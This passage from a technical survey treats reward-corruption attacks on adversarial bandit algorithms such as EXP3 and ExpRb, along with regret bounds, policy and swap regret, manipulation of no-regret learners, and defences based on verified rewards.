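The designer sets one extra number, Φ (phi), the largest attack cost the learner should withstand. For each arm, ExpRb also stores q, which starts at 1 and tracks the lowest probability with which the learner has drawn that arm. When the learner draws an arm with probability p, the bonus works as follows.

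1. If p is at or above q, the bonus is 0 and the record stays the same.
2. If p is below q, the bonus is Φ × (1 − p/q) or 1, whichever is smaller.
3. The record then drops to p, but by no more than a fraction 1/Φ of its current value.

Suppose Φ is 100 and an arm's record is 0.10. If the learner draws the arm at a probability of 0.0995, the bonus is 0.5 and the record becomes 0.0995. If it draws the arm at 0.05, the formula gives 50, but the bonus is capped at 1, so the record drops only to 0.099. Further draws at 0.05 each add a bonus of 1 until the record falls to 0.05, which takes about 69 draws. The cap of 1 is enough because an attacker can't reduce a single reward by more than 1.

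Without the record, an arm that stayed at 0.05 would receive bonuses for the rest of the game, and a bad arm would soon look good.

ExpRb also divides the bonus by the arm's probability, which magnifies the bonus in the same way as the attacker's corruption. Suppose the attacker uses its whole budget of 100 on an arm while the arm's probability is 0.01. This lowers the arm's total estimated reward by 100/0.01 = 10,000. By the time the arm's lowest probability so far has fallen from 1 to 0.01, the bonuses have raised the same total by 100 × (1/0.01 − 1) = 9,900. The shortfall here is 100, and it is never more than the attacker's budget, Φ. Before the division, these bonuses add up to at most 100 × ln(100), or about 460.

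### The regret bound for a known budget

If nobody attacked the arm, those 460 units are simply errors in its favour, and they make the learner play a bad arm too often. Random exploration keeps every probability at or above η/K, so the bonuses for all K arms total at most KΦ × ln(K/η). Adding this to the usual regret of EXP3 gives a bound of order

√(KT log K) + KΦ log T

against any attacker who spends at most Φ. An attacker who raises the target's reward instead of lowering a rival's gets no magnification in this argument. False rewards on the arms the learner plays change its own total only by the amount of the tampering.

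If Φ grows as √T, so does the bound, up to a logarithmic factor, but the Φ term dominates in games of realistic length. For two arms and a million rounds, the constants in Yang and colleagues' proof give a limit on true regret of roughly 17Φ + 4,000. When Φ is 1,000, that limit is about 21,000, compared with 1,665 for tuned EXP3 without an attack.

Wang and colleagues prove that the factor of K in front of the budget is unavoidable, using games in which one arm always gives a small reward and the others give none. Whenever the learner plays the good arm, the attacker changes its reward to 0. With a reward of 0.1 and a budget of 1,000, the attacker can do this for 10,000 plays. If there are ten arms, at least five of them get no more than 10,000 plays each in the first 50,000 rounds. If the good arm is one of these, the learner has seen only zeros and missed at least 4,000 in reward.

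### When the designer doesn't know the budget

One reviewer of Yang and colleagues' paper objected that an algorithm is less relevant in practice if it needs to know the attacker's budget. Another asked whether any algorithm could achieve regret of order √T + Φ without knowing Φ. A theorem in the same paper implies that none can.

The theorem applies to any learner that does not account for attacks and has regret of order √T on two-armed problems. The result for EXP3 in an earlier section is a corollary. In the proof, the attacker makes one problem look exactly like another.

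Suppose half of all visitors would buy product A and 60% would buy product B. Whenever the site shows B and the visitor buys it, the attacker erases the purchase with probability one third, so B appears to sell to only 40% of visitors. The learner gets the same feedback as it would in a shop with no attacker where A sells to 50% of visitors and B to 40%. If its regret in that shop is at most 1,665 over a million rounds, it shows B at most 16,650 times on average. In the real shop, it therefore shows A, the worse product, more than 983,000 times on average, for a true regret of over 98,000. The attacker erases an average of 0.2 purchases each time the site shows B, or at most 3,330 in all on average.

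That total does not depend on the gap between the products. With a wider gap, the attacker has to erase more purchases per showing, but the learner abandons B sooner, so the total remains at most twice the regret bound. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of the result that Zuo quotes: a budget of twice the learner's regret guarantee is enough to make its regret grow in proportion to T on some problem. Yang and colleagues' theorem requires a slightly larger budget because their proof counts each altered round as a full unit of corruption.

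A learner with regret of order √T + Φ for every unknown Φ would contradict this result. Under an attack with Φ equal to a few times √T, its regret would be of order √T by that bound but of order T by this result.

Wang and colleagues show how a learner's robustness to attack trades off against its regret without one. Let C be the total size of the attack, and suppose the learner's regret is at most of order T^α + C^β. An attack of order T^α can cause regret of order T, so T^(αβ) must be at least T, and β must be at least 1/α. If α is one half, the attack adds a term of order C², and the guarantee fails once C reaches √T. If α is three quarters, the term is C^(4/3) and the guarantee holds until C reaches T^(3/4), but the learner accepts regret of order T^(3/4) even without an attack. Leaving out constants, over a million rounds the first learner withstands attacks of up to about 1,000 and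 the second up to about 31,600. The regret each accepts without an attack is about as large as the largest attack it withstands.

Choosing Φ for ExpRb involves the same trade-off. Setting Φ to T^0.7 gives a regret bound of order T^0.7 log T against every attack up to that size, even if the designer does not know the exact budget, but the bound is just as high when there is no attack.

For fixed reward distributions, Wang and colleagues also give algorithms that adjust to an unknown budget as well as these limits allow. One works in phases, each twice as long as the last, and drops any arm whose average is clearly too low. Its comparisons of averages include an allowance for tampering, which starts large and later halves from phase to phase. Once the allowance is smaller than the actual attack, the algorithm may drop the best arm, but the arms it keeps are close enough to the best that the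 extra regret is still of order KC². Bogunovic and colleagues had already used the same idea for linear bandits.

Another of their algorithms runs about log₂ T copies of a learner, or 20 for a million rounds. Each copy is tuned for a different attack budget, and Exp3.P chooses which copy to follow. The algorithm's regret is of order KC√T, up to logarithms. A different selection rule gives regret of order √(KC) × T^(2/3), which grows more slowly than T even for some attack budgets well above √T.

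*A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) confirms the pattern for a broader class of models. The algorithm needs only an upper limit on the budget, but if the attacker sees the learner's action, no algorithm can in general match the known-budget rate for every unknown budget. The paper also discusses an earlier method for choosing among copies with different assumed budgets, which matches that rate under a weaker form of corruption, where the attacker must fix its changes before the algorithm picks a copy.

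Bogunovic and colleagues found one setting where the learner doesn't need to know the attacker's budget. If the features that describe each round vary enough, a greedy algorithm that never explores on purpose has near-optimal regret under attack.

### Arms that share features

ExpRb treats the arms as unrelated, but a shop might describe its products by d features, such as price, category and brand, and assume that rewards are a linear function of them. In an adversarial linear bandit, that function can change arbitrarily from round to round. Reports about one arm also affect the estimates for others, so a false report about a rarely played arm can distort the estimates for other arms too.

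Liu and colleagues were the first to study this problem with corrupted reports. For a known budget C, and ignoring logarithmic factors, they prove regret of order d√T + √d × C under weak corruption and √(d³T) + dC under strong corruption. The two bounds measure C differently, as an earlier section explained. Their algorithm for strong corruption redraws any action whose report would carry too much weight, so no single false report can shift the estimates far. But it must work in a space with about d² dimensions, which increases the first term by a factor of √d. With 25 features, that term is five times as large as the usual regret without corruption.

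Di and Gu removed the extra factor in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (October 2026). Their algorithm assigns each arm a number called a radius, which can grow during the game but never shrink. A false change of one unit shifts an arm's estimated reward by at most three times that arm's radius, whichever arm the learner drew. An attacker with budget C can therefore shift an arm's total estimate by at most 3C times its final radius. The algorithm gives each arm an advantage that is proportional to its radius and large enough to cancel this shift.

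The radius serves much the same purpose as ExpRb's record. If the arms have nothing in common, an arm's radius is always at least 1/p, where p is the lowest probability the arm has had so far. In both algorithms, a false report about a rarely chosen arm can still do a lot of damage, but the learner can calculate the worst case and allow for it.

For K arms, Di and Gu's algorithm has regret of order √(dT log K) + dC, up to logarithms, and no algorithm can improve the second term by more than logarithmic factors. With one feature per arm, the bound has the same form as ExpRb's, but it is stronger because it holds with high probability in a single run and allows the environment to react to the learner. For general sets of actions, the bound is d√T + dC. However, the proof replaces the set with a grid whose size grows exponentially with d, and nobody has found an efficient algorithm with the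 same rate.

Di and Gu also assume that the learner knows C, so their result does not get around the limits for unknown budgets.

### Why Tsallis-INF's robustness doesn't carry over

Tsallis-INF (Zimmert and Seldin, 2018) withstands corruption without assuming a limit on the total amount, but only if the attacker acts before the algorithm draws an action. It is similar to EXP3 but uses a different formula to turn estimated losses into probabilities. Its regret grows as log T when losses come from fixed distributions and as √(KT) when they are arbitrary, and it doesn't require the user to specify which case applies.

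Tsallis-INF also does well when an adversary corrupts losses drawn from fixed distributions. If the changes total C and the best arm's average loss is lower than any other's by at least Δ, the corruption adds regret of order √(CK log T/Δ). *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (Masoudian and Seldin, 2021) refines this bound and describes a more general setting in which the average losses may rise and fall as long as the gaps between arms stay fixed. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) proves that no algorithm can do better by more than a logarithmic factor. These results measure regret on the corrupted losses, and regret on the true losses can be up to 2C higher.

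The proof uses the identity that the learner's expected loss in a round equals the sum, over all arms, of each arm's probability times its loss. This holds if the losses do not depend on which arm the learner draws, but Ito points out that it can fail when an attacker changes the loss after seeing the draw.

Such an attacker can shift the estimate for a rarely played arm by far more than it changes the reported losses, as with EXP3. The identity holds again if C also counts the changes planned for arms the learner doesn't draw. For the simple template in the easy game, C then totals a million over a million rounds, so a bound on true regret that includes 2C doesn't exclude any possible outcome.

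Yang and colleagues remark that Tsallis-INF, even without being given the attacker's budget, should have lower regret than ExpRb in environments with fixed gaps. This can be true only if the attacker tampers with the losses before the learner draws an arm, because their theorem covers Tsallis-INF and the proof uses two arms with a fixed gap.

Tsallis-INF may even take less corruption to hijack than EXP3. Like Auer and Chiang's algorithm, it would stop playing the rival in the easy game after about log T plays.

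### Tests of ExpRb

Yang and colleagues tested ExpRb against an attacker who changed the best arm's reward to 0 whenever the learner played it, until a fixed budget ran out. They averaged results over 100 runs. In a game of T = 10,000 rounds with an attack budget of order √T, EXP3 did much worse than without the attack, while ExpRb's regret still grew more slowly than the number of rounds. They then varied the budget from T^0.25 to T^0.7. EXP3 became sharply worse when the budget reached about √T, while ExpRb tolerated heavier attacks.

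Ma and Zhou's attacker has no fixed budget and corrupts the losses as much as the learner's behaviour requires. They ran it against ExpRb for a million rounds with Φ set to T^0.5, T^0.7 and T^0.9. The target's true loss is always 0.5 in the easy game and 1 in the hard game, while the rival's is 0 in both.

| Game | Assumed budget | Target's share of plays | Attack cost | Cost as a multiple of the budget |
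|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | none (EXP3) | 98.5% | 14,500 | – |
| Easy | 1,000 | 98.3% | 17,300 | 17 |
| Easy | 15,800 | 89.7% | 103,000 | 6.5 |
| Easy | 251,000 | 63.2% | 368,000 | 1.5 |
| Hard | none (EXP3) | 92.4% | 114,000 | – |
| Hard | 1,000 | 89.7% | 140,000 | 140 |
| Hard | 15,800 | 66.5% | 362,000 | 23 |
| Hard | 251,000 | 50.7% | 515,000 | 2.1 |

(For the easy game, the paper misprints the number of target plays under ExpRb as multiples of 10⁶ instead of 10⁵. The percentages are correct and agree with the attack costs.)

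The attacker exceeded the assumed budget in all six tests of ExpRb, so the regret bound never applied. Ma and Zhou acknowledge that their attack falls outside ExpRb's assumptions. Wang and colleagues call such protection "robust-or-not", because an algorithm built for a certain budget may have regret proportional to T once the attacker exceeds that budget. With an assumed budget of 1,000, ExpRb did hardly better than EXP3, and its true regret in the easy game was over 490,000.

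The larger assumed budgets reduced the target's share, but mainly because they make ExpRb slow to prefer any arm. In the easy game, the attacker reports a reward of 0.5 for the target and 0 for the rival. As the rival's probability falls below its record, the rival earns bonuses, which settle at about 0.5 per draw because at that level the two arms look equally good. From then on, the rival's probability can fall only as fast as its record, and each draw lowers the record by about 0.5/Φ of its value. With Φ at 15,800, the rival still has about a 3% chance of being drawn in the last of the million rounds.

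If we add up these average changes over the whole game, the rival gets about 10% of plays with a budget of 15,800 and 37% with a budget of 251,000. Ma and Zhou measured 10.3% and 36.8%.

The bonus depends only on how the arms' probabilities change, so it also delays learning from uncorrupted losses. Without an attack, the two arms in this game still differ by 0.5, but in the rival's favour. By the same calculation, ExpRb with a budget of 251,000 would then play the better arm only about 63% of the time, for a regret of around 184,000. With a budget of 15,800, its regret would be about 50,000.

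In the hard game, the target's reported advantage averages only about 0.04 per round. At the largest assumed budget, the bonuses nearly cancel this advantage, and the attacker spends 515,000 to get little more than half the plays.

### What a known budget rules out

If the attacker stays within Φ, the bound limits how often the learner can play a target that is clearly worse than the best arm. The table uses the approximate limit of 17Φ plus 4,000 for two arms and a million rounds. The learner could play a target in every round without exceeding the limit if the target's true gap is below the value in the last column.

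| Assumed budget | Limit on true regret | Gap needed for any protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 0.02 |
| 5,000 | 89,000 | 0.09 |
| 15,800 | 273,000 | 0.27 |
| 251,000 | none | no gap is enough |

A budget of 5,000 is about three times what an attacker needs to hijack tuned EXP3 in the easy game. With Φ set to 5,000, the same attacker could make ExpRb play the target in at most about 18% of rounds on average. In longer games, a hijack is still impossible if the gap stays fixed and Φ grows more slowly than T/log T.

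ExpRb's protection is useful only over a limited range of budgets. In this game, an attacker with 1,000 units would probably run out before it could hijack tuned EXP3, which would then return to the better arm without any defence. Above about 29,000 units, ExpRb's bound no longer rules out the learner playing the target in every round. The designer also needs a reason to believe that the attacker will stay within the chosen budget. On a network route, the risk of detection may limit how much traffic an attacker can add, and regular checks of the reported losses could limit other kinds of tampering.

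Arms with nearly equal losses, such as those in Ma and Zhou's example with a gap of 0.001, remain vulnerable at any assumed corruption budget Φ. A larger Φ protects against more corruption but also widens the range of gaps for which the bound gives no protection.

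## Whether a stronger notion of regret would resist manipulation

The guarantees for ExpRb and the other algorithms in the last section still use regret against the best single arm. A designer could ask for a stricter guarantee instead. Policy regret accounts for how the environment reacts to the learner, and low swap regret limits what an opponent can gain by changing its behaviour partway through a game. Each guarantee protects against some opponents, but neither stops an attacker who alters the reported losses.

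### Policy regret

Ordinary regret keeps the table of losses fixed, even when the environment would have reacted differently to another arm. Arora, Dekel and Tewari point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) that this comparison describes an impossible situation, in which the learner plays another arm but the adversary still responds to the learner's original choices.

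An algorithm can have low regret without learning anything useful. Suppose the environment gives every arm a loss of 1 in the round after the learner plays a certain arm. A learner that keeps playing this arm has almost no regret, because all the other arms look just as bad.

Policy regret lets the environment's reactions change too:

policy regret = (learner's expected total loss) − (total loss if the learner had played the best single arm from the start)

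Suppose product B's loss on the shopping site is always 0.25 lower than product A's. But whenever the site shows B, a rival shop cuts its price for the next visitor, which adds 0.5 to both products' losses in that visitor's round.

| Product shown in the previous round | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.5 |

With the past held fixed, B is better in every round, so the site's ordinary regret grows by 0.25 each time it shows A. But always showing A would lose 0.25 per round, while always showing B would lose 0.5, so the site's policy regret grows by about 0.25 each time it shows B. Over a million rounds, the two kinds of regret add up to about 250,000 whatever the site does, so it cannot keep both low. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proved that such conflicts exist. It also showed that the conflict disappears when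 both players in a two-player game use no-regret algorithms whose probabilities change slowly, as EXP3's do, provided that policy regret covers only reactions to a limited number of recent rounds.

### What policy regret can guarantee

No algorithm can keep its policy regret low against every environment whose losses depend on the learner's past choices. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this with an environment where only the first choice matters. If the learner starts with arm A, every arm has a loss of 1 in every later round, and otherwise every arm has a loss of 0. A learner that chooses its first arm by coin toss loses about 500,000 on average over a million rounds, while always playing B would lose nothing. Its ordinary regret is 0, because the two arms have the same loss in every round. With K arms, the learner must start with at least one of them with probability 1/K or more, and the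 environment can set all later losses to 1 when the learner starts with that arm.

An environment can also target EXP3 by giving each arm a loss equal to the probability that EXP3 will play it. With two arms and probabilities p and 1 − p, EXP3's expected loss in each round is p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half. Its expected loss over a million rounds is therefore at least 500,000. A learner that always played the same arm would lose only about 830 in total if the environment simulated tuned EXP3, because the simulated EXP3's probability of playing that arm would soon become small.

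The outlook is better if the environment has limited memory, meaning each loss depends only on the current arm and those played in the last m rounds. Arora and colleagues adapt an ordinary no-regret algorithm to this case by grouping the rounds into blocks. The learner plays one arm throughout a block, then gives the algorithm the block's average loss as if it were the loss from a single round. Only the losses in the first m rounds of a block can depend on arms played in the previous block. If the block is much longer than m, its average loss is therefore close to what it would have been if the learner had always played that arm.

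This method gives EXP3 policy regret of order T^(2/3). For two arms and a million rounds, the blocks are about 47 rounds long, and the policy regret is at most about 42,700 if the environment has a memory of one round. The site in the rival-shop example would therefore show B at most about 171,000 times. The 2012 paper left open whether a better rate was possible, but a later lower bound showed that T^(2/3) is the best rate for bandit feedback.

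The opponent's memory remains the main obstacle in more complex settings. In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) study games in which the players' actions also change the state of play. They prove that efficient learning is impossible if the opponent has unlimited memory or changes how it reacts over time. Their algorithms achieve policy regret of order √T against opponents that have limited memory, react in a fixed way, and respond similarly to similar strategies. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) widens the comparison from a single fixed action to strategies that can change during the game.

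### An opponent who changes strategy halfway

An opponent can also exploit a learner without altering any reported losses. Suppose the two repeatedly play a game in which each player's payoff depends on both players' actions. The learner uses a no-regret algorithm, and the opponent knows this and plans ahead.

A natural benchmark for the opponent is its Stackelberg value. This is the highest average payoff it can get by committing to a strategy, possibly a random mixture of actions, and letting the other player choose the best response. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, show that an opponent can get at least about this much against any no-regret learner if none of the learner's actions is redundant. The opponent repeats a mixture close to its Stackelberg strategy, and the learner settles on the best response.

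The opponent can sometimes do better by changing its strategy during the game. Deng and colleagues prove this for mean-based learners. If an arm's total reward so far is more than γT below that of the best arm, a mean-based learner plays it with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks towards zero as T grows.

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017) introduced the term "mean-based" and lists commonly used variants of EXP3 as examples. *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) confirms this for a version of EXP3 that is also no-regret, with a learning rate of t^(−1/3) and a random exploration rate of t^(−1/4). It adds that many other algorithms are mean-based only with suitable settings. In EXP3, the ratio of two arms' weights depends on the difference between their estimated totals. With the learning rate tuned for two arms and a million rounds, a difference of 10,000 makes one weight about 4,100 times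 the other. The estimates are noisy, but deliberate exploration limits the noise.

The table shows the game that Deng and colleagues use, with one small payoff set to 0.1. Each cell gives the opponent's payoff and then the learner's.

| | Learner: Left | Learner: Middle | Learner: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent: Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Opponent: Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, which gives it a payoff of 2. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the opponent gets −2. If it plays Top at least half the time, it gets 0 or less on average when the learner plays Right, and always gets 0 when the learner plays Left. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

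Now suppose the opponent plays Top for the first 500,000 rounds and Bottom for the other 500,000. For simplicity, assume the learner always plays the arm with the highest total so far.

| Rounds | Opponent | Learner | Opponent's payoff | Learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 500,000 | Top | Left | 0 | 50,000 |
| 500,001 to 550,000 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50,000 |
| 550,001 to 1,000,000 | Bottom | Right | 900,000 | 0 |

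During the first half, Left's total rises to 50,000, Right's stays at 0 and Middle's falls to −500,000. After the switch, Left loses its lead within 50,000 rounds, and the learner moves to Right. Middle is now the best response, but its total takes the whole second half to recover, so the learner keeps playing Right until the end.

The opponent averages 0.9 per round, and its average approaches 1 as 0.1 is replaced by smaller values. A real mean-based learner would shift between arms more gradually, but Deng and colleagues show that the opponent still gains about 1 per round in long games.

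The learner has no ordinary regret. It finishes with a total of 0, the same as if it had always played Middle or always played Right. Always playing Left would have given it −450,000.

*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) gives a general way to calculate the most an opponent can average against any no-regret learner. In this game, the limit is about 1.05 per round, so the switch at halfway already achieves most of it. The same kind of manipulation works in markets, where a seller facing a mean-based buyer can capture the full value of the goods to the buyer, which is more than the best fixed price would earn (reviewed in Hartline, 2026, *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*).

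### Swap regret

Ordinary regret hides the learner's mistake in this game because it adds up all the rounds. Playing Middle would have been terrible in the first half and very good in the second, and the two cancel out.

For each arm, swap regret compares the learner's reward in the rounds when it played that arm with what the best replacement arm would have earned in those rounds. In the example, the learner played Right in 450,000 rounds, and the opponent played Bottom in all of them. Middle would have earned 1 in each, so the learner's swap regret is 450,000.

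This limits what the opponent can gain. In the rounds where the learner played a given arm, the frequencies of the opponent's actions form a mixed strategy. If the learner's swap regret per round is close to zero, that arm was close to the best response to the mixture, unless the learner rarely played it. The opponent would have earned about the same average payoff by committing to this mixture and having the learner respond with that arm. That average cannot be much above the Stackelberg value, the most the opponent can get from any such commitment. The same applies to every other arm, and so to the game as a whole.

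Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a way to turn an ordinary no-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret. The learner runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each arm, and each copy recommends a set of probabilities. The learner then sets its overall probabilities so that it follows each copy with the same probability as it plays that copy's arm. Each copy learns mainly from rounds in which the learner is likely to play that copy's arm, so in the example, the copy for Right learns little until the learner moves to Right. That copy soon shifts its recommendation to Middle, which is earning 1 per round. The learner then switches to Middle, and the opponent loses 2 per round.

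A learner with only two arms doesn't need this construction. Ordinary regret leaves out only one replacement rule, which is to exchange the two arms, and the gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from always playing one and always playing the other. So if tuned EXP3's ordinary regret is at most 1,665, its swap regret is at most 3,330. With two arms, EXP3 is safe from opponents who manipulate it through play alone, but Ma and Zhou's simulated attacker still hijacked it with false reports.

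Low swap regret may take a long time to provide useful protection. Hartline describes a game in which the opponent's Stackelberg value is 0, but a learner with average swap regret r can let the opponent gain r/ε per round, where ε is an arbitrarily small payoff in the game. If ε is 0.01, average swap regret of only 0.005 is enough for the opponent to average 0.5 per round.

A stronger guarantee doesn't always give the learner a better result, either. Brown and colleagues describe games in which a player facing a swap-regret learner does at least as well with ordinary no-regret learning as with swap-regret learning, whichever specific algorithms the two players use.

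### Which algorithms an opponent can manipulate

Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, call a learner non-manipulable if its opponent gains nothing in the long run by changing strategy over time, whatever the opponent's payoffs are. With one learner and one opponent, a no-regret algorithm has this property exactly when it has low swap regret, but Hartline notes that games with private information or several moves per round require stronger conditions.

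Low swap regret also doesn't prevent manipulation when several learners face the same opponent. Collina and colleagues give an example in which an opponent and two learners each choose 0 or 1. Both learners use Blum and Mansour's method and want to match the opponent, while the opponent wants them to choose different numbers. If the opponent alternates between 0 and 1, both learners stay close to 50/50 and disagree in about half of the rounds. If the opponent instead draws its numbers from a fixed distribution, chance runs of 0s or 1s push both learners in the same direction, and they disagree less often. The proved difference is only about 0.00001 per round, but it doesn't shrink as the game gets longer.

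Collina and colleagues also construct algorithms that protect a group of learners jointly, but these must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Finding one is believed to be intractable in large games, and they prove that no efficient algorithms can give this protection in all games unless that belief is wrong.

### Why false reports still work

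In the game with Top and Bottom, the opponent can choose only its own action, and the rules determine what the learner receives. The opponent has to change its behaviour over time because no fixed strategy that usually plays Bottom makes the learner play Right. An attacker who controls the reported losses doesn't need to change its behaviour, because it can make the target look best in every round.

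In the easy case, Ma and Zhou's template gives the target a loss of at most 1 − ρ and every other arm a loss of 1. If the learner plays the target in every round, the effect on each kind of regret follows directly from the definitions, though none of these papers states it as a theorem.

- Its ordinary regret on the reported losses is 0, because no other arm has a lower total.
- Its swap regret is 0, because replacing the target with any other arm would raise the loss in every round.
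- Its policy regret is 0, because each loss in the template depends only on the round and the arm. The environment has fixed the true losses in advance, so a different history of play would leave the table unchanged.

The three measures also agree if the learner sometimes plays other arms. The best replacement rule changes all of those plays to the target and leaves the rest alone, which amounts to playing the target throughout. The learner's regret of every kind is therefore

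the sum of (1 − the target's loss) over all rounds in which it plays another arm.

In the simulation of the easy game, the learner's regret of 7,250 on the reported losses is therefore also its swap regret and policy regret.

An attacker can thus use a bound on swap or policy regret, just like a bound on ordinary regret, to limit how often the learner plays arms other than the target. The block version of EXP3 has a policy regret bound of about 21,300 when the environment has no memory. With ρ at 0.5, it plays other arms at most about 42,700 times in a million rounds. This is far above the limit of 3,330 for tuned EXP3, but the target still gets more than 95% of plays. Playing in blocks makes the attack less efficient in the same way as slow learning does, because the learner updates its weights less often.

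The argument also holds when the target's true loss is always 1. The shrinking margin keeps the target's reported loss below every other arm's in each round, so always playing the target still leaves no regret of any kind.

Non-manipulability doesn't help because it only ensures that an opponent can't do better than by playing a fixed strategy. The simple template is already a fixed strategy for an attacker who controls the reports, and the learner's best response to it is to play the target every time.

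### Redesigning a game

The same method works on several learners at once. Besides the shrinking margin described earlier, which steers players towards an outcome with extreme payoffs, Ma and colleagues have a simpler design for less extreme cases. The designer leaves the payoffs of the desired outcome unchanged and alters the others so that each player does better with its assigned action, whatever the others do. If the players' regret grows as √T, the number of departures from the desired outcome and the designer's total cost also grow as √T, as in the easy case with one learner.

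The designer sets the whole table of payoffs before the players move, but pays only for changes to the payoffs of the outcome they reach. It therefore doesn't need to see their actions first, though it must know the original game.

For each player, the other players are an environment that reacts to its actions, so ordinary regret has the weakness that Arora and colleagues identified. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but using policy regret instead would not protect the players from manipulation. In Ma and colleagues' design, a player's highest possible loss from the assigned action is no higher than its lowest possible loss from any other action. A player that always takes the assigned action therefore has no policy regret, however the other players might react.

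They tested the design on three well-known games, with players running Exp3.P.

In the volunteer's dilemma, each of three players prefers that someone else volunteer, but all of them suffer a large loss if nobody does. The designer wanted everyone to volunteer. In the tragedy of the commons, two farmers share a pasture, and each additional sheep lowers the price of all the others. Left to themselves, the farmers would graze 12 sheep each, but 10 each would earn them more in total. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects each do better by informing on the other, although both would be better off if neither talked. The designer in this game was a mafia boss who wanted both to stay silent.

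| Game | Desired outcome, 10,000 rounds | Desired outcome, 10 million rounds | Cost per round, 10,000 rounds | Cost per round, 10 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's dilemma | 60% | 98% | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Tragedy of the commons | 41% | 98% | 9.4 | 0.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85% | 99% | 0.71 | 0.03 |

The costs are in each game's own units. At the desired outcome, for example, each farmer earns about 31.6 per round, so a cost of 0.5 is less than 1% of the farmers' combined income.

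In the prisoner's dilemma, the boss raises the loss for informing on a silent partner from 1 to 2.5, and lowers the silent partner's loss from 5 to 1.5. Both suspects then stay silent and lose 2 each, whereas they would lose 4 each if both informed. The scheme benefits the boss and the suspects, but not the police.

Whether a redesign harms the players depends partly on whether they receive the new payoffs. If a government pays a subsidy for volunteering, the money is real, so a player who responds to it also has low regret on its true payoffs. In rock-paper-scissors, Ma and colleagues' designer makes up the result and tells each player whether they won, so low regret on these reports doesn't protect the players' true payoffs.

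## Checking the reported losses

In a template attack, the learner receives exactly the feedback it would receive in an honest game with different losses. No rule that uses only the reported losses can tell the two games apart, so a reliable defence needs information that the attacker cannot alter. Ma and Zhou called defence against target promotion an open problem in 2023. Later work has produced several new attacks and better algorithms for known corruption budgets, but apparently no defence designed to stop an attacker from making EXP3 favour a target arm.

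### Verified rewards when distributions are fixed

*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that can check some of its rewards. In any round, the learner can ask for the true reward of the arm it plays, perhaps through a secure channel or an audit, instead of accepting the report. The attacker sees every play and can change any unchecked reward to any value between 0 and 1.

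Secure-ETC, a simple defence, checks every play at the start of a game of T rounds until it has identified the best arm with at most a 1/T chance of error. It then plays that arm from then on and ignores all further reports, so false reports never affect its choices. Leaving out constants, it needs about (log T)/Δ² checks for each worse arm, where Δ is that arm's gap to the best one. Over a million rounds, that is about 55 checks for an arm with a gap of 0.5 and 34,500 for an arm with a gap of 0.02.

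Secure-ETC's regret grows only as log T, as it would without an attacker, no matter how many rewards the attacker changes. Rangi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep this rate if its number of checks grows more slowly than log T. Because Secure-ETC has a small chance of exploring until the game ends, they also give a version of UCB with built-in checks. Its regret and number of checks grow at the same rates as Secure-ETC's.

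These learners rely on fixed reward distributions. If one product sells best in early December, Secure-ETC may settle on it and keep showing it after the holidays, without further checks that could reveal a change in demand.

A fixed limit on the number of checks weakens the guarantee. If the learner can make at most N checks and the attacker has no limit, the learner's regret is at least of order T√(K/N) for some set of distributions. This is consistent with the log T result because the gap between the arms may depend on N. With two arms and 10,000 checks, a gap of about 0.014 is too small to detect reliably, and over a million rounds it can add about 14,000 to the learner's regret.

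If the attacker also has a limited budget, the learner can again make use of unchecked reports. Rangi and colleagues' Secure-BARBAR checks the early plays of each arm and later limits how far the arm's reported average can move from its checked average. Its guarantee covers only attackers who act before the learner draws an arm. For attackers who act afterwards, Rangi and colleagues outline a similar method that requires the learner to know the budget, and they leave open the case where the budget is unknown.

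Shi (2026), in *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits*, extends the idea to a team of learners. If every learner adds its colleagues' raw data to its own, one false report can mislead the whole team. Shi's learners instead recommend arms to each other and attach a range for the arm's true value, calculated only from checked rewards, so the others can ignore recommendations that lack good evidence. Shi proves that when the attacker can corrupt a constant share of all feedback, the team cannot keep its regret low without checks, but on the order of K log T/Δ² checks are enough, where Δ is now the smallest gap. This result also assumes fixed distributions.

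### Updating EXP3 only on checked losses

EXP3 can be combined with checks on the reported losses without assuming that losses come from fixed distributions. The bound below is derived from the regret proof in the first section and is not a published theorem about this attack.

1. The learner draws an arm, plays it and receives the reported loss as usual.
2. With probability q, it then checks the true loss.
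3. If it makes a check, it divides the true loss by q and by the arm's probability, and uses the result to update the arm's weight. Otherwise it leaves all the weights alone.

An arm with probability p now has a non-zero estimate with probability of at most pq, and the estimate averages

p × q × loss/(pq) = loss.

The estimates are therefore unbiased for the true losses, and the reported losses never affect the weights. However, the estimates are noisier. In the original proof, the term p(i) e(i)² averages loss² for each arm. With checks, it averages loss²/q, so the regret on true losses is at most

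(ln K)/η + ηKT/(2q).

The best learning rate is η = √(2q ln K/(KT)), which gives

regret ≤ √(2KT ln K/q).

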